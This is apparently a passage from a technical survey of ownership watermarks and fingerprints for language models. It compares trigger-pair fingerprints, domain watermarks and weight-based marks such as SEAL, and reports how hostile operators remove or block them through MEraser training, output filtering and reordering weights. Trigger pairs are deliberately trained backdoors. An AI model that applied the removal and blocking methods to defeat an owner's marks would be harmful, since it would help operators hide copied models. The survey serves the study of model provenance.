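| Alpaca, LoRA | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Alpaca, full | 0 / 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 0 / 0 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Dolly, full | 0.2 / 0.2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 0 / 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Mathematics, full | 0 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
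| French, LoRA or full | 0 / 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Fine-tuning on French conversations is the hardest of these tests for the French watermark, because the data come from the watermark's own domain. The conversations are from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After fine-tuning, each answer carried a weaker signal, but 100 answers were enough to detect the watermark on Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning made only one pass through this data, so the result doesn't show how long the watermark would last if an operator kept training on French.

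The French watermark also passed every other test, including quantization, pruning and various hidden instructions. Pruning half the weights made both trigger-pair systems fail on all three models. When given a hidden instruction to reply only in English, the models mostly did, but their English replies to French prompts still carried a weaker signal that the pooled test could detect.

The test flagged none of the three unmarked originals, although so small a sample cannot confirm an FPR of one in 1,000.

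### Why the trigger pairs had survived better before

The teams that invented the two trigger-pair systems had reported much better survival. For Instructional Fingerprinting, a stricter pass mark cannot explain the difference, because Gloaguen and colleagues required only one match from eight secret prompts, while most tests in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* required all ten.

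The choice of models is a more likely cause. The original experiments mostly used base models with six to thirteen billion weights, which had not been through assistant training. The retest used smaller assistants and put the secret prompts into their chat format. The largest of its three models kept the mark best.

The training recipe had also changed when *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison. That study followed the published code for Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains on eight secret pairs, eight similar prompts that should not trigger the secret answer, and 112 ordinary instructions. The original paper used ten pairs and 50 ordinary instructions. Training on the similar prompts makes accidental triggering less likely, but it might also make the real pairs easier to disrupt.

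For Scalable Fingerprinting, how matches are counted probably matters most. Nasery and colleagues checked a single token, and 77% of their 1,024 pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the model on longer answers with an unusual third token, and counted a match only if the model reproduced the whole answer exactly. Their test required 401 matches out of 1,024, or 39%. If fine-tuning changed the model's choice at 2% of positions, independently of one another, 36% of 50-token answers would still match, and the test would fail.

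Sun and colleagues also required exact matches and found none out of 1,024 after fine-tuning on any of four datasets. Requiring fewer matches would not have helped, but checking only for the unusual token might have. An owner could choose that looser test in advance.

One of the tests was also unusually hard on Scalable Fingerprinting. Both retests took its secret prompts from Dolly and later fine-tuned the marked models on Dolly. Dolly contains ordinary answers to those prompts, so the fine-tuning may have directly trained the models to give those answers instead of the secret ones. In normal use, an operator's training data would be unlikely to contain the owner's prompts.

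Trigger pairs sometimes pass such tests. Sun and colleagues also tested CTCC, whose trigger is a relation between several turns of a conversation. All 95 test conversations still produced the secret behaviour after each of the four fine-tuning runs.

### What French-speaking users lose

The watermark barely changed the models' scores on multiple-choice and similar tests. On a set of French tests, Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. But its written French got worse. GPT-5-mini's average rating of its French answers fell from 6.90 to 4.82 out of ten, while the average for general questions in English fell only from 6.86 to 6.64. The smallest model used an English word in a French answer about repairing a leaking tap, recommending "un little tube PVC".

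Hwang and colleagues found that the original evaluation had understated this damage. The figure reported as perplexity was the model's average uncertainty about its next token. They rebuilt the marked Llama-3.1-8B and had it answer 500 creative-writing prompts in French. Properly measured perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and a language model's rating of the answers fell from 7.76 to 3.73.

A weaker boost does less damage but makes the watermark harder to detect. With δ = 2, perplexity was still more than twice that of the unmarked model. With δ = 1, the watermark fell below the detection threshold under the hardest change tested. Gloaguen and colleagues had detected a watermark with δ as low as 0.5, but only in a model that had not been changed since it was marked.

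Hwang and colleagues suggest boosting fewer tokens instead, since an owner who pools many answers doesn't need much signal in each one. Their "near-tie" rule boosts a green token only if its logit is close to the highest one. Suppose "maison" (house) has a logit of 10, its synonym "demeure" has 9.5 and the stray English word "little" has 4. If "maison" is red and the other two are green, the ordinary boost of 4 makes "little" about 1/7 as likely as "maison", up from about 1/400. With a cutoff of 1, the near-tie rule boosts only "demeure".

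To check a text, the owner runs it through the unmarked original and scores only the positions where the top two tokens were close. On Llama-3.1-8B, Hwang and colleagues set the cutoff so that 30% of positions in the training text qualified, and perplexity rose by only 2%. A text of 256 tokens was too short to reach their threshold of z = 4, but 1,000 answers from the unchanged model gave a z-score of 17.

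In a control experiment to check that the choice of tokens mattered, boosting random green tokens with the same total probability raised perplexity by 11%. The near-tie rule therefore removes most of the harm to French speakers, at least when the owner can collect hundreds of answers.

### Keeping the domain secret

The method also depends on the operator not knowing the domain. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that an operator who knew the domain could block every prompt in it, but argue that this would harm the service. How much harm it would do depends on the service. A general chatbot that blocked French prompts would lose its French users, but an English-language coding assistant could refuse them and lose very little.

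The watermark could also reveal its domain by appearing in answers to prompts from other domains. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Qwen2.5-3B in the mathematics domain and found no detectable signal in 1,000 answers about code, medicine or general topics. In contrast, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found p-values below 0.01 in about 35% of responses to prompts from outside the watermark's domain.

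Choosing a less obvious domain can weaken the test. Detection worked for both mathematics and medicine on unchanged models, but the number of answers needed varied with the domain, because predictable text carries less watermark. An owner who chooses mathematics for secrecy may therefore need more answers than one who chooses French.

### A retest with mathematics prompts

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues tested the method with mathematics as the secret domain. They first trained the watermark on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and could detect it in only one of three models. When they switched to OpenMathInstruct, the mathematics data that Gloaguen and colleagues had used, the watermark was detectable in all three at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The p-values were 2 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen2.5-3B, far lower for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama-3.2-3B.

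Both Qwen models continued to pass under all 19 changes of settings, prompts, precision and pruning. The Llama model failed under seven of them, including a lower sampling temperature. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets and repeated the ownership tests. The last column of this table is for PROSE, their own method:

| Fine-tuning data | Instructional Fingerprinting, matches out of 8 | Scalable Fingerprinting, matches out of 1,024 | Mathematics watermark, p-value | PROSE, matches out of 100 |
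|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 99 |
| OpenMathInstruct | 2 | 0 | 0.34 | 87 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0 | 0.00096 | 98 |
| French conversations | 1 | 0 | 0.0019 | 99 |

The mathematics watermark passed only after fine-tuning on Dolly, and barely. It clearly failed after further training on mathematics, its own domain, whereas the French watermark had survived fine-tuning on French conversations.

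However, this watermark was already weak before the fine-tuning. A p-value of 2 in 10 million corresponds to a z-score of about 5. If the answers contained 50,000 distinct pairs, only about 26% of them were green, compared with 25% by chance. The example of a badly weakened watermark had a higher share of green tokens, at 27%.

The training probably explains part of this. Sun and colleagues inserted the watermark with LoRA, as they did for every method they compared. They trained on 1,000 examples, 500 of them mathematics, in batches an eighth the size of those in the original experiments. LoRA may also have disadvantaged the trigger pairs, since *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* found that pairs inserted this way were easier to erase.

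The retest therefore doesn't refute the French results, but it does show that the method can fail when the domain is predictable and the training recipe is lighter. It also shows that an owner should measure the watermark's strength before release, because if the unchanged model barely passes the detection test, fine-tuning only has to weaken the watermark slightly to make the test fail.

### The controls in the retest

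Sun and colleagues also ran the test on the unmarked originals, and none passed on mathematics prompts. The unmarked Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had a p-value of 0.45.

They then gave the marked models 1,000 general instructions from Alpaca, where the watermark should not appear. Two of the 60 p-values fell below 0.001, both from the marked Qwen2.5-7B. One occurred when the model was instructed to think step by step, and the other occurred after 4-bit quantization. If the p-values were well calibrated and the settings independent, 60 tests would produce 0.06 such results on average.

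On general prompts, 19 of the marked model's 20 p-values were below 0.1, but the unmarked Qwen2.5-7B already had a p-value of 0.014 on the same prompts. The watermark may have leaked into general answers, or the key may have coloured green many of the English word pairs this model uses most often. An owner who sees a low p-value outside the secret domain can't tell these explanations apart without testing more keys or more unmarked models.

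### PROSE: a secret way of ending an answer

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, PROSE, that keeps the secret domain but drops the green tokens. It puts the watermark in the structure of an answer's last sentence. The owner writes four secret sentence structures for the domain, each described by the relations between its parts rather than its exact words. For example, "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" share one structure.

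Another language model writes solutions to maths problems, each meant to end with a sentence that has one of the secret structures. Software converts that sentence into a graph of its meaning, replaces particular words and numbers with placeholders, and rejects the solution if the graph differs too much from the intended structure. To embed the watermark, the owner then fine-tunes the model on 500 accepted solutions and 500 ordinary instructions.

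To check a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new maths problems, and a language model judges whether each last sentence fits any of the secret structures. The threshold comes from a calculation:

threshold = 100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) = 21.5, rounded up to 22

The 0.0295 is a cautious upper limit on how often an unmarked model would match by chance, based on three unmarked models that each had no matches in 100 answers. The second term allows for random variation at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

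PROSE passed in all 57 combinations of three models and 19 changes, and the fine-tuned models scored at least 87 out of 100. Accuracy on maths problems didn't fall. A medical version also survived the four fine-tuning runs, with 87 to 95 matches.

The threshold of 22 is too low for medicine, because the unmarked models matched the medical structures in 6 to 10 answers out of 100. Repeating the calculation with that rate gives a threshold of about 35. The marked models still passed the higher threshold easily, but reusing 22 would give a higher false positive rate than intended.

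PROSE also spreads easily to models that learn from the marked model's answers. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 answers, only 50 of them to maths problems, and it matched in 57 of 100 tests. None of the other marks they tested passed to the new model. This would help an owner whose licence forbids training on the model's answers. But a match alone would not show that a firm had copied the weights, as with a distilled text watermark.

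## Marks read from the parameters: SEAL and its predecessors

Almost all the marks so far have to show in what the model writes, so fine-tuning can hide or erase them by changing the answers. An owner who can get hold of the suspect's weights can look for a mark there instead, and such a mark need not affect the answers at all. (GaussMark also puts secret numbers into the weights, but its test looks for their effect in text.)

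Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, credit Uchida and colleagues (2017) with the first scheme of this kind, a watermark for image classifiers. To read each bit, the owner multiplied the weights of one layer by a different set of secret numbers and added up the products. A positive total meant 1 and a negative total meant 0. During training, an extra penalty pushed each total to the correct side of zero.

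### A secret pattern across 10,000 weights

A simplified version shows why such a mark can outlast fine-tuning. Suppose the owner picks 10,000 weights and gives each a secret sign, +1 or −1, at random. The owner then multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results:

S = Σᵢ sᵢ × wᵢ

If the weights in an unmarked model average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 10,000 terms mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2.

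To mark the model, the owner adds 0.001 to every weight assigned a plus sign and subtracts 0.001 from every weight assigned a minus sign. Each change is only a twentieth of a typical weight, but every change raises the sum, for a total increase of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, or five standard deviations. An unmarked model would score that high for only about one random pattern in 3.5 million.

Suppose someone then fine-tunes the model, and every weight drifts by about 0.001, the same distance the mark moved it. If the drift is unrelated to the secret pattern, each weight's drift is about as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, so the sum changes by only about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. Even if the drift were ten times larger, the sum would change by only about 1.

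Unlike a red-green watermark, a mark that doesn't affect the answers gives training no reason to remove it.

Quantization does little harm to the mark for a similar reason. Suppose it rounds every weight to a multiple of 0.008, a step eight times as large as the mark. The mark then moves only about one weight in eight to a different level, but it moves each of those by 0.008, so the sum still rises by about 1,250 × 0.008 = 10. The rounding errors change the sum by only about 0.23.

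### Aligned drift and reordering

The direction of the drift matters far more than its size. If every weight moved by 0.001 against its secret sign, the sum would fall by 10, erasing the mark. Merging the marked model equally with the unmarked original halves every shift, so the mark adds only 5 to the sum, while the background deviation stays at 2.

An owner who kept the original weights can subtract them before computing the sum. This removes the background of 2, leaving a signal of 10 against a drift of 0.1. In a dispute, however, the owner would also have to show that the original weights are genuine.

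Reordering the weights is a greater threat to the mark. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so anyone can shuffle them and adjust the next layer to match. The model gives the same answers, but the shifted weights are now in positions with unrelated signs. The mark therefore contributes about 0.1 to the sum instead of 10, even though all the shifts are still present.

### LineageMark: several marks in one model

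Open models often pass through several developers, and each may want to prove its contribution. In the example above, a second developer could add another mark with a new secret pattern. Since the two patterns are unrelated, the second mark would change the first developer's sum by only about 0.1.

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) develops this idea into a full scheme. Each contributor's key selects groups of weights and assigns every weight a plus or minus sign. The sign of a group's signed sum gives one bit of a 32-bit message. The contributor leaves a group unchanged if its sum is already far enough on the correct side of zero, and otherwise spreads the missing amount evenly over the weights that are safest to change.

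The contributor finds these weights by looking for directions in the model's internal activity that matter to its predictions but change little under compression and noise. This search takes sample text and considerable computing, but it is needed only when adding the mark. Reading the mark requires only the key and the suspect model's weights. Many matrices hold copies of each bit, and sums further from zero count for more when the copies are combined.

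Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on three models from the OPT family, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The first developer marked the original model. Three more contributors then took turns, each fine-tuning all the weights on medical, legal or mathematical data before adding a mark. At every stage, all the marks could be read with no wrong bits. In a separate test, all 12 marks in one model were also readable.

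Two older weight-based schemes, EmMark and ELLMark, did much worse. After one round of medical fine-tuning, EmMark's reader recovered only 44% of the first mark's bits, less than the 50% or so expected from guessing. ELLMark scored higher, partly because its reader produced high scores even with incorrect keys. In the final medical model, it recovered 80% of the bits on average with the correct keys and 77% with incorrect ones.

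Zhang and colleagues accept a LineageMark claim if at least 24 of the 32 bits match. One of 200 tests with incorrect keys passed. Random guessing would pass about 0.35% of the time, which is too often for an owner who checks many models. Requiring at least 28 matching bits would lower this to about one in 100,000 and would still have accepted every mark in the main experiment.

The scheme weakens under stronger changes. The main experiment used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned at 10⁻⁴, the reader recovered 29 of the 32 bits, and at 10⁻² it recovered 25. After they randomly pruned 60% of the weights, one of the four marks had 27 correct bits. They give no benchmark scores for these runs, so the models may have been badly damaged as well.

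The paper reports no tests of merging or reordering. The key selects weights by their position in a matrix, so a consistent shuffle should make every mark unreadable until the original order is restored. Restoring it would require a reference copy, which the scheme was designed to do without.

### A guarantee against fine-tuning, and its premises

According to the drift argument, fine-tuning is unlikely to erase a mark, but it still could. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for one kind of network in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*. Their mark is a watermark in the sense used here, and the preprint was titled *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*.

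The proof concerns convolutional filters, small sets of weights that an image network slides across a picture. A filter might have three weights, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and three inputs that are always equal. Its output then depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent changes all three by the same amount. If each rises by 0.1, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, and the differences between neighbours are still 0.3. However long such training continues, it doesn't change a mark stored in those differences.

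Tang and colleagues express this in terms of frequencies. If a filter's input is uniform, certain frequency components of the filter never change during training. Real inputs vary, so the owner adds a separate module to the network and smooths everything that enters it. Some gentle variation remains, so the guarantee is only approximate. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's adjustment separately.

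In tests on the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-18, the mark was fully detectable after fine-tuning on new image collections. It also survived rescaling and reordering of the filters. To compare the filters, the owner needs the suspect's weights and a copy of the original module.

The premise that protects the mark from training also makes the mark easy to overwrite. In the three-weight example, an attacker could replace every weight with their average, 0.2. The output would stay the same, but the differences between the weights, which carry the mark, would disappear.

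Tang and colleagues try to prevent overwriting by training the classifier to fail when noise alters the module. Such noise lowered AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 44%, and ResNet-18's from 92% to 72%. They didn't test an attack that deletes the module and retrains the rest of the network.

The proof doesn't apply to an ordinary language model, whose matrices have no equivalent of neighbouring pixels and whose inputs are not smooth. A similar rule does hold, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along directions spanned by its inputs. A mark in unused directions would be safe from fine-tuning, but an attacker who found those directions could overwrite the mark without harming the model.

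### Using the order itself as the mark

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change a model's answers, so an owner can also use their order as the mark. For example, if a layer with two units computes 3 × f(2x) + 5 × f(7x), swapping the units gives 5 × f(7x) + 3 × f(2x), which is the same function. A large layer has thousands of units, so the owner can give every customer a copy with a different order. An owner can also mark a model by rescaling it, such as by doubling the numbers leaving one layer and halving the weights that receive them, which leaves the answers unchanged too.

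A simple version is fragile, because a customer can shuffle the units again. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, add redundancy. Llama 2 7B has 65 places where the owner can choose an order. Each of its 32 blocks has one for the attention heads and one for the units of the feed-forward layer, and the last is the order of the numbers that represent each token. The owner marks a copy in four steps:

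1. The owner gives the copy an identifier, one of about 16.8 million possible numbers.
2. A Reed-Solomon code, a standard method of protecting data against errors, turns the identifier into 65 numbers. Any one of them is enough to recover it.
3. A secret rule converts each number into an order in which no unit keeps its original place.
4. The owner rearranges the model accordingly.

To read the identifier, the owner compares the suspect model's weights with the original's. For each matrix, a matching algorithm pairs the suspect's columns with the original's to minimize the total distance between paired columns. The pairing is guaranteed to be correct if no column has changed by more than half the distance between the two most similar original columns. Fine-tuning usually changes a column far less than that.

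The secret rule uses only a tiny fraction of all possible orders, so if an attacker shuffles one place at random, the result almost never corresponds to a valid number. The owner can then recognise the damage and ignore that place. Knowing which places are damaged lets the code recover from 64 of them instead of 32.

Luan and colleagues tested six models with one to eight billion weights. They could still read every order after quantizing the weights to as few as 2 bits and after pruning up to 70% of them. Fine-tuning with LoRA on up to 100 million tokens damaged one order in one model, and the code corrected it. The identifiers were still readable after the longest runs, which badly reduced the models' performance.

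Marking changed perplexity by at most 0.001. It still changed the most likely next token at about 1% of positions in most of the models and nearly 8% in Gemma-7B, because computers round differently when they add numbers in a new order.

The error-correcting code can't recover the identifier if an attacker shuffles all 65 places. Shuffling needs no training and leaves the model's answers essentially the same. The owner's reordering of Llama 2 7B took four seconds. Luan and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can remove the identifier this way. None of their four million random attempts on two smaller models produced another valid identifier.

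Even then, the attacker has hidden only which copy leaked. The suspect model's columns would still match the original's, which is evidence, even without a watermark, that the suspect model was derived from the original.

Luan and colleagues didn't test merging, but they expect it to disrupt the orders. Averaging two differently ordered copies would mix unrelated units and probably ruin the model. To merge the copies, someone would first have to align their units, which might restore the original order.

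Guo and colleagues use a product of two sets of attention weights that stays the same when one set is rescaled and the other is rescaled by the inverse. The owner alters 50 rows of the embedding table so that multiplying them by this product, using a secret key, gives almost zero. To test a suspect model, the owner puts its weights back in their original order and checks whether the real key gives a result closer to zero than random keys do. Guo and colleagues report that the mark withstands reordering, rescaling and fine-tuning, but the owner again needs the original weights.

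### SEAL: marking how a model represents facts

Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, put the mark in the model's internal activity instead of in individual weights. At each layer, a model represents every token by a long list of numbers, the hidden state. SEAL changes the hidden states for a set of secret facts, one for each bit:

1. The owner chooses a fact that the model already predicts with high confidence, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
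2. The owner draws two random directions at right angles to each other, one for the bit 0 and one for 1.
3. An optimisation program turns the hidden state for "Paris" toward the direction for the secret bit, while making sure that the model still answers "France".
4. The owner calculates a small change to the feed-forward weights that produces the new hidden states for all the chosen facts and disturbs other text as little as possible.

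With access to the weights, the owner runs the suspect model on each fact and checks which of the two directions the hidden state is closer to. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1), the direction for 0 is (1, 0) and the direction for 1 is (0, 1). The hidden state's cosine similarity is 0.95 with the direction for 0 and 0.32 with the direction for 1, so the bit is 0.

Dai and colleagues argue that an attacker can't remove the mark without losing the facts. This is too strong, because the owner changed the hidden state for "Paris" without changing the answer, and further training could change it again. A better reason to expect the mark to last is that training doesn't specifically push the hidden state toward the other secret direction.

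They didn't test reordering. Shuffling the units inside the feed-forward layers would not affect this reading, since the hidden states stay the same, but shuffling the dimensions of the hidden states would scramble it unless the owner restored their order first.

### Reading SEAL through a service

SEAL also has a test that works without the weights if the service returns its logits for certain tokens. Dai and colleagues call this black-box access, but it is grey-box access in the terms used here. The owner can't run the test on a service that returns only text, and a service that returns scores for only the few most likely tokens may leave out the ones the owner needs.

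Before release, the owner shifts the model's hidden states slightly in each secret direction and records which tokens' logits change most. These changes form a signature for each possible bit. Later, the owner prompts the suspect model about the secret facts and checks which signature better matches its logits.

Fine-tuning also changes the logits for unrelated reasons. To correct for this, the owner queries the suspect model about a separate set of facts, measures how far its logits have drifted from the marked model's, and adjusts the signatures. In tests on five models, this lowered the share of wrong bits from 5–16% to at most 1.6%. The printed formula for the adjustment doesn't follow from Dai and colleagues' statistical model, so these results are better evidence than the derivation that the adjustment works.

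The location of the mark matters much more for this test than for the one that uses the weights. When the mark was only in layer 5, fine-tuning left 48% of the bits wrong, no better than guessing. With layer 30 the figure was 8%, and with layers 5, 15 and 30 together it was 1.6%.

### SEAL's results after changes to the model

Dai and colleagues tested SEAL on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They altered the marked models by full fine-tuning, LoRA, 8-bit quantization, merging, and training them to imitate another model. With access to the weights, they misread at most 0.95% of the bits on average for any message length and type of change. Without it, they misread an average of 1.21% after full fine-tuning and 4.10% in the worst case, after merging.

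These changes were milder than they sound. By default, the training changed only layers 5 to 10, because Dai and colleagues assumed that attackers would focus on shallow layers. They also tried training other groups of layers, including the three that held the mark, and at most 3.1% of the bits were wrong. But they don't describe any run that changed every layer, as full fine-tuning does. In the merging test, the marked model made up 70% of the mix and a fine-tuned version of it made up the rest, so both models carried the mark.

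Dai and colleagues inserted messages of up to 1,024 bits, and after fine-tuning, the test that doesn't use the weights still recovered all but three of the bits. But longer messages do more harm to the model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by an average of 4.5 percentage points with 64 bits and 9.7 with 512. Dai and colleagues call the overall effect negligible, but a developer might not accept changes this large in a flagship model. They give no benchmark results for 1,024 bits.

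An owner rarely needs that many bits to identify a copy. Dai and colleagues recommend claiming ownership only if every bit matches, which an unrelated model would do by chance once in 2⁶⁴ tests with a 64-bit message. That rule is needlessly strict, because after fine-tuning, three of five models each had one wrong bit in the test that doesn't use the weights, and the owner would have missed them. Allowing up to three wrong bits would have caught all five, with a chance of a false match of about two in a quadrillion. This calculation holds for any unrelated model if the owner drew the bits at random before seeing that model, but it doesn't cover a rival who chooses a key afterwards.

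### SEAL against its rivals

Dai and colleagues also compared SEAL with 11 other methods. For each of the six source models, they used six derived models and six unrelated ones. Their strictest measure counts only results with a false positive rate of at most 5%. With just six unrelated models, this amounts to the share of derived models that scored higher than every unrelated one. The table gives the range across the six source models:

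| Method | Evidence used | Derived models above all unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights | 100% |
| HuRef and REEF | Weights | 100% |
| PDF | Weights | 67–100% |
| Gradient | Weights | 33–100% |
| SEAL | Logits | 100% |
| LLMmap and SEF | Answers or logits | 0–67% |
| TRAP and MET | Answers or logits | 0–33% |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Answers or logits | 0–33% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, two versions | Answers or logits | 0% |

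The results for the two trigger-pair systems agree with the later retests, in which both usually failed after fine-tuning. But the comparison favours SEAL because it uses exact logits for tokens that the owner chose in advance, while a trigger pair needs only a text reply. Six unrelated models are also too few to show that any of these methods has a low false positive rate.

HuRef and REEF, which compare properties of unmarked models, did as well as SEAL when the weights were available. An owner who can inspect a suspect model's weights and only wants to know whether they derive from a particular model may therefore not need a mark. SEAL's advantage there is that its mark carries a message, which can also identify the customer whose copy leaked.

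## Hostile operators and false claims of ownership

Most of the tests so far simulate people who change a model for ordinary reasons and don't care whether it carries a watermark. An owner with a serious complaint may face someone who wants to defeat the watermark and can either train it out of the weights or leave it there and keep the owner from detecting it. A dishonest claimant may also use a watermark to claim a model that someone else trained.

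### Why surviving fine-tuning is not enough

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, tested the same trigger pairs against ordinary fine-tuning, deliberate removal and blocking. They marked models of seven or eight billion weights with three schemes: Instructional Fingerprinting, Microsoft's Chain and Hash, and Implicit Fingerprint, whose prompts and answers read like normal text. Fine-tuning on Alpaca-GPT4 removed none of the marks. The removal method from Zhang, Xu and colleagues' *MEraser* (2025) suppressed 90–100% of the secret answers. To test blocking, Fu and colleagues left the marked weights unchanged and combined each model's output with that of two others. One combination method blocked every secret answer, and another blocked 78–100% on average, depending on the scheme.

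A hostile operator can read how a published scheme works and choose changes that damage the mark, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data is unrelated to it. The operator can also block detection without changing the weights, so even a mark that no training could erase might be easy to block. Even if a mark survives, it doesn't show who added it.

Durability can even make blocking easier. A firmly learned pair lasts longer, but the model also gives its answer unusually high probability, which makes the answer easier for the operator's software to detect. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* notes that training the pairs more weakly doesn't solve this, because weak pairs fade under ordinary fine-tuning.

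### Ten schemes against a hostile operator

That study is also the broadest test of blocking. Its lead researcher, Nasery, also led the work on Scalable Fingerprinting, one of the ten schemes the study attacks. The team assumed that the operator has the weights and knows the published method, but doesn't know the owner's secret prompts or keys. They also assumed that the operator has no other model of equal quality, and that the owner can only send prompts to the service.

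Seven of the schemes use trigger pairs. Two of these, FPEdit and EditMF, insert the pairs by editing particular weights instead of fine-tuning. RoFL and ProFLingo add nothing to the model and search for strange prompts that it already answers in a distinctive way. The last scheme is the ETH Zurich team's domain watermark, with medicine as the secret domain. The table gives the share of the owner's prompts that no longer revealed the model:

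| Main weakness | Scheme | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact memorised answers | Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash, Implicit Fingerprint, FPEdit | 100% |
| Exact memorised answers | EditMF | 94% |
| Recognisable prompts | MergePrint, RoFL, ProFLingo | 100% |
| Statistical traces | Domain watermark | 65% |

MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo use a computer search to produce their prompts. These prompts look nothing like what customers write, so an operator can refuse them and still serve customers.

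Memorised answers are vulnerable because the owner looks for particular words. Accepting the answer anywhere in the reply defeated the simplest attacks, but stronger attacks still made about 95% of Chain and Hash prompts and 90% of FPEdit prompts fail. EditMF's pairs concern invented novels, so the owner can ask about the same character in several ways and count one correct reply as a match. With four wordings, EditMF did better on a Llama model, where about 70% of the checks failed, but nearly 95% failed on a Qwen model.

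The operator lost little of the model's usefulness in achieving this, and almost none by refusing strange prompts. On tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and factual recall, the models kept about 90% or more of their original average score, and over 94% in the attacks on Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting and Chain and Hash.

The domain watermark held up best. Its word preferences also appeared in answers on other subjects, so the operator could learn and counteract some of them. This raised the median p-value from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, and the model kept 92% of its usefulness. But these p-values are for single answers, and the scheme was designed to pool a thousand. If 35 of 100 answers still have p-values below 0.01, when an unmarked model should produce about one, the owner has strong evidence. The abstract's claim that the attacks bypass authentication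 "completely" for all ten schemes is therefore too strong.

The team didn't attack reasoning models, models that use tools, or marks that the owner reads from the weights.

### MEraser: removing trigger pairs from the weights

An operator who wants to publish a copied model has to remove the mark itself, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the operator's filters. Zhang and colleagues removed three kinds of trigger pairs from three models of about seven billion weights. Their method breaks the link between prompts and answers with a short round of training, then repairs the model with another. In all nine combinations of model and trigger type, the share of working pairs fell from 100% to zero.

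The whole process used fewer than 1,000 training examples, compared with about 52,000 in Alpaca, and required no knowledge of the secret prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used an unmarked model to train a small add-on, then applied it to marked copies without further training. It removed most of the marks, although 37.5% of the pairs survived in one case.

Scores on standard tasks fell only slightly, and some rose. For Instructional Fingerprinting, however, removal and repair raised perplexity by 52% in the marked Llama 2 and more than doubled it in AmberChat. For the other two schemes, perplexity ended lower than before, apparently because the marking itself had harmed the models.

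An operator who doesn't know the secret prompts also can't be sure that the removal has worked. Fu and colleagues found that MEraser needed different settings for each scheme, which makes it harder to use against an unknown mark.

Three teams got different results for ordinary fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, it erased every Chain and Hash pair but no Instructional Fingerprinting pairs. Fu and colleagues found that it erased neither. The ETH Zurich team had found that Instructional Fingerprinting usually failed after fine-tuning. The teams used different models and data, so we can't use these tests to rank the schemes in general.

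### Chain and Hash: letting a formula choose the answers

Someone can try to claim an innocent developer's model by picking out trigger pairs after its release. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that honest owners therefore need to show that they knew their pairs before the release.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, take the choice of answers away from the claimant. They use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from a chosen number to a text. The owner makes the pairs in four steps:

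1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, the owner computes the hash of that question joined to the full set of questions and the full list of answers.
3. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the answer from the list.
4. The owner trains the model to give that answer.

Every hash covers the whole set, so changing one word in one question reassigns all ten answers. If a claimant finds that someone else's model outputs "Sure" in response to a strange question, the hash will probably assign that question a different answer.

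Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim when two of the ten answers match. They measured that unmarked models give the assigned answer less than once in 1,000 times. At that rate, the chance that an unmarked model passes is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

This is a low rate for accidents, but a threshold of two matches gives weak protection against fraud. A claimant would need about 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, attempts to match all ten answers by luck but only about 22,000 to match two, and could discard the failed attempts in private. A judge should therefore require more matches, or proof that the claimant fixed the questions before the suspect model existed.

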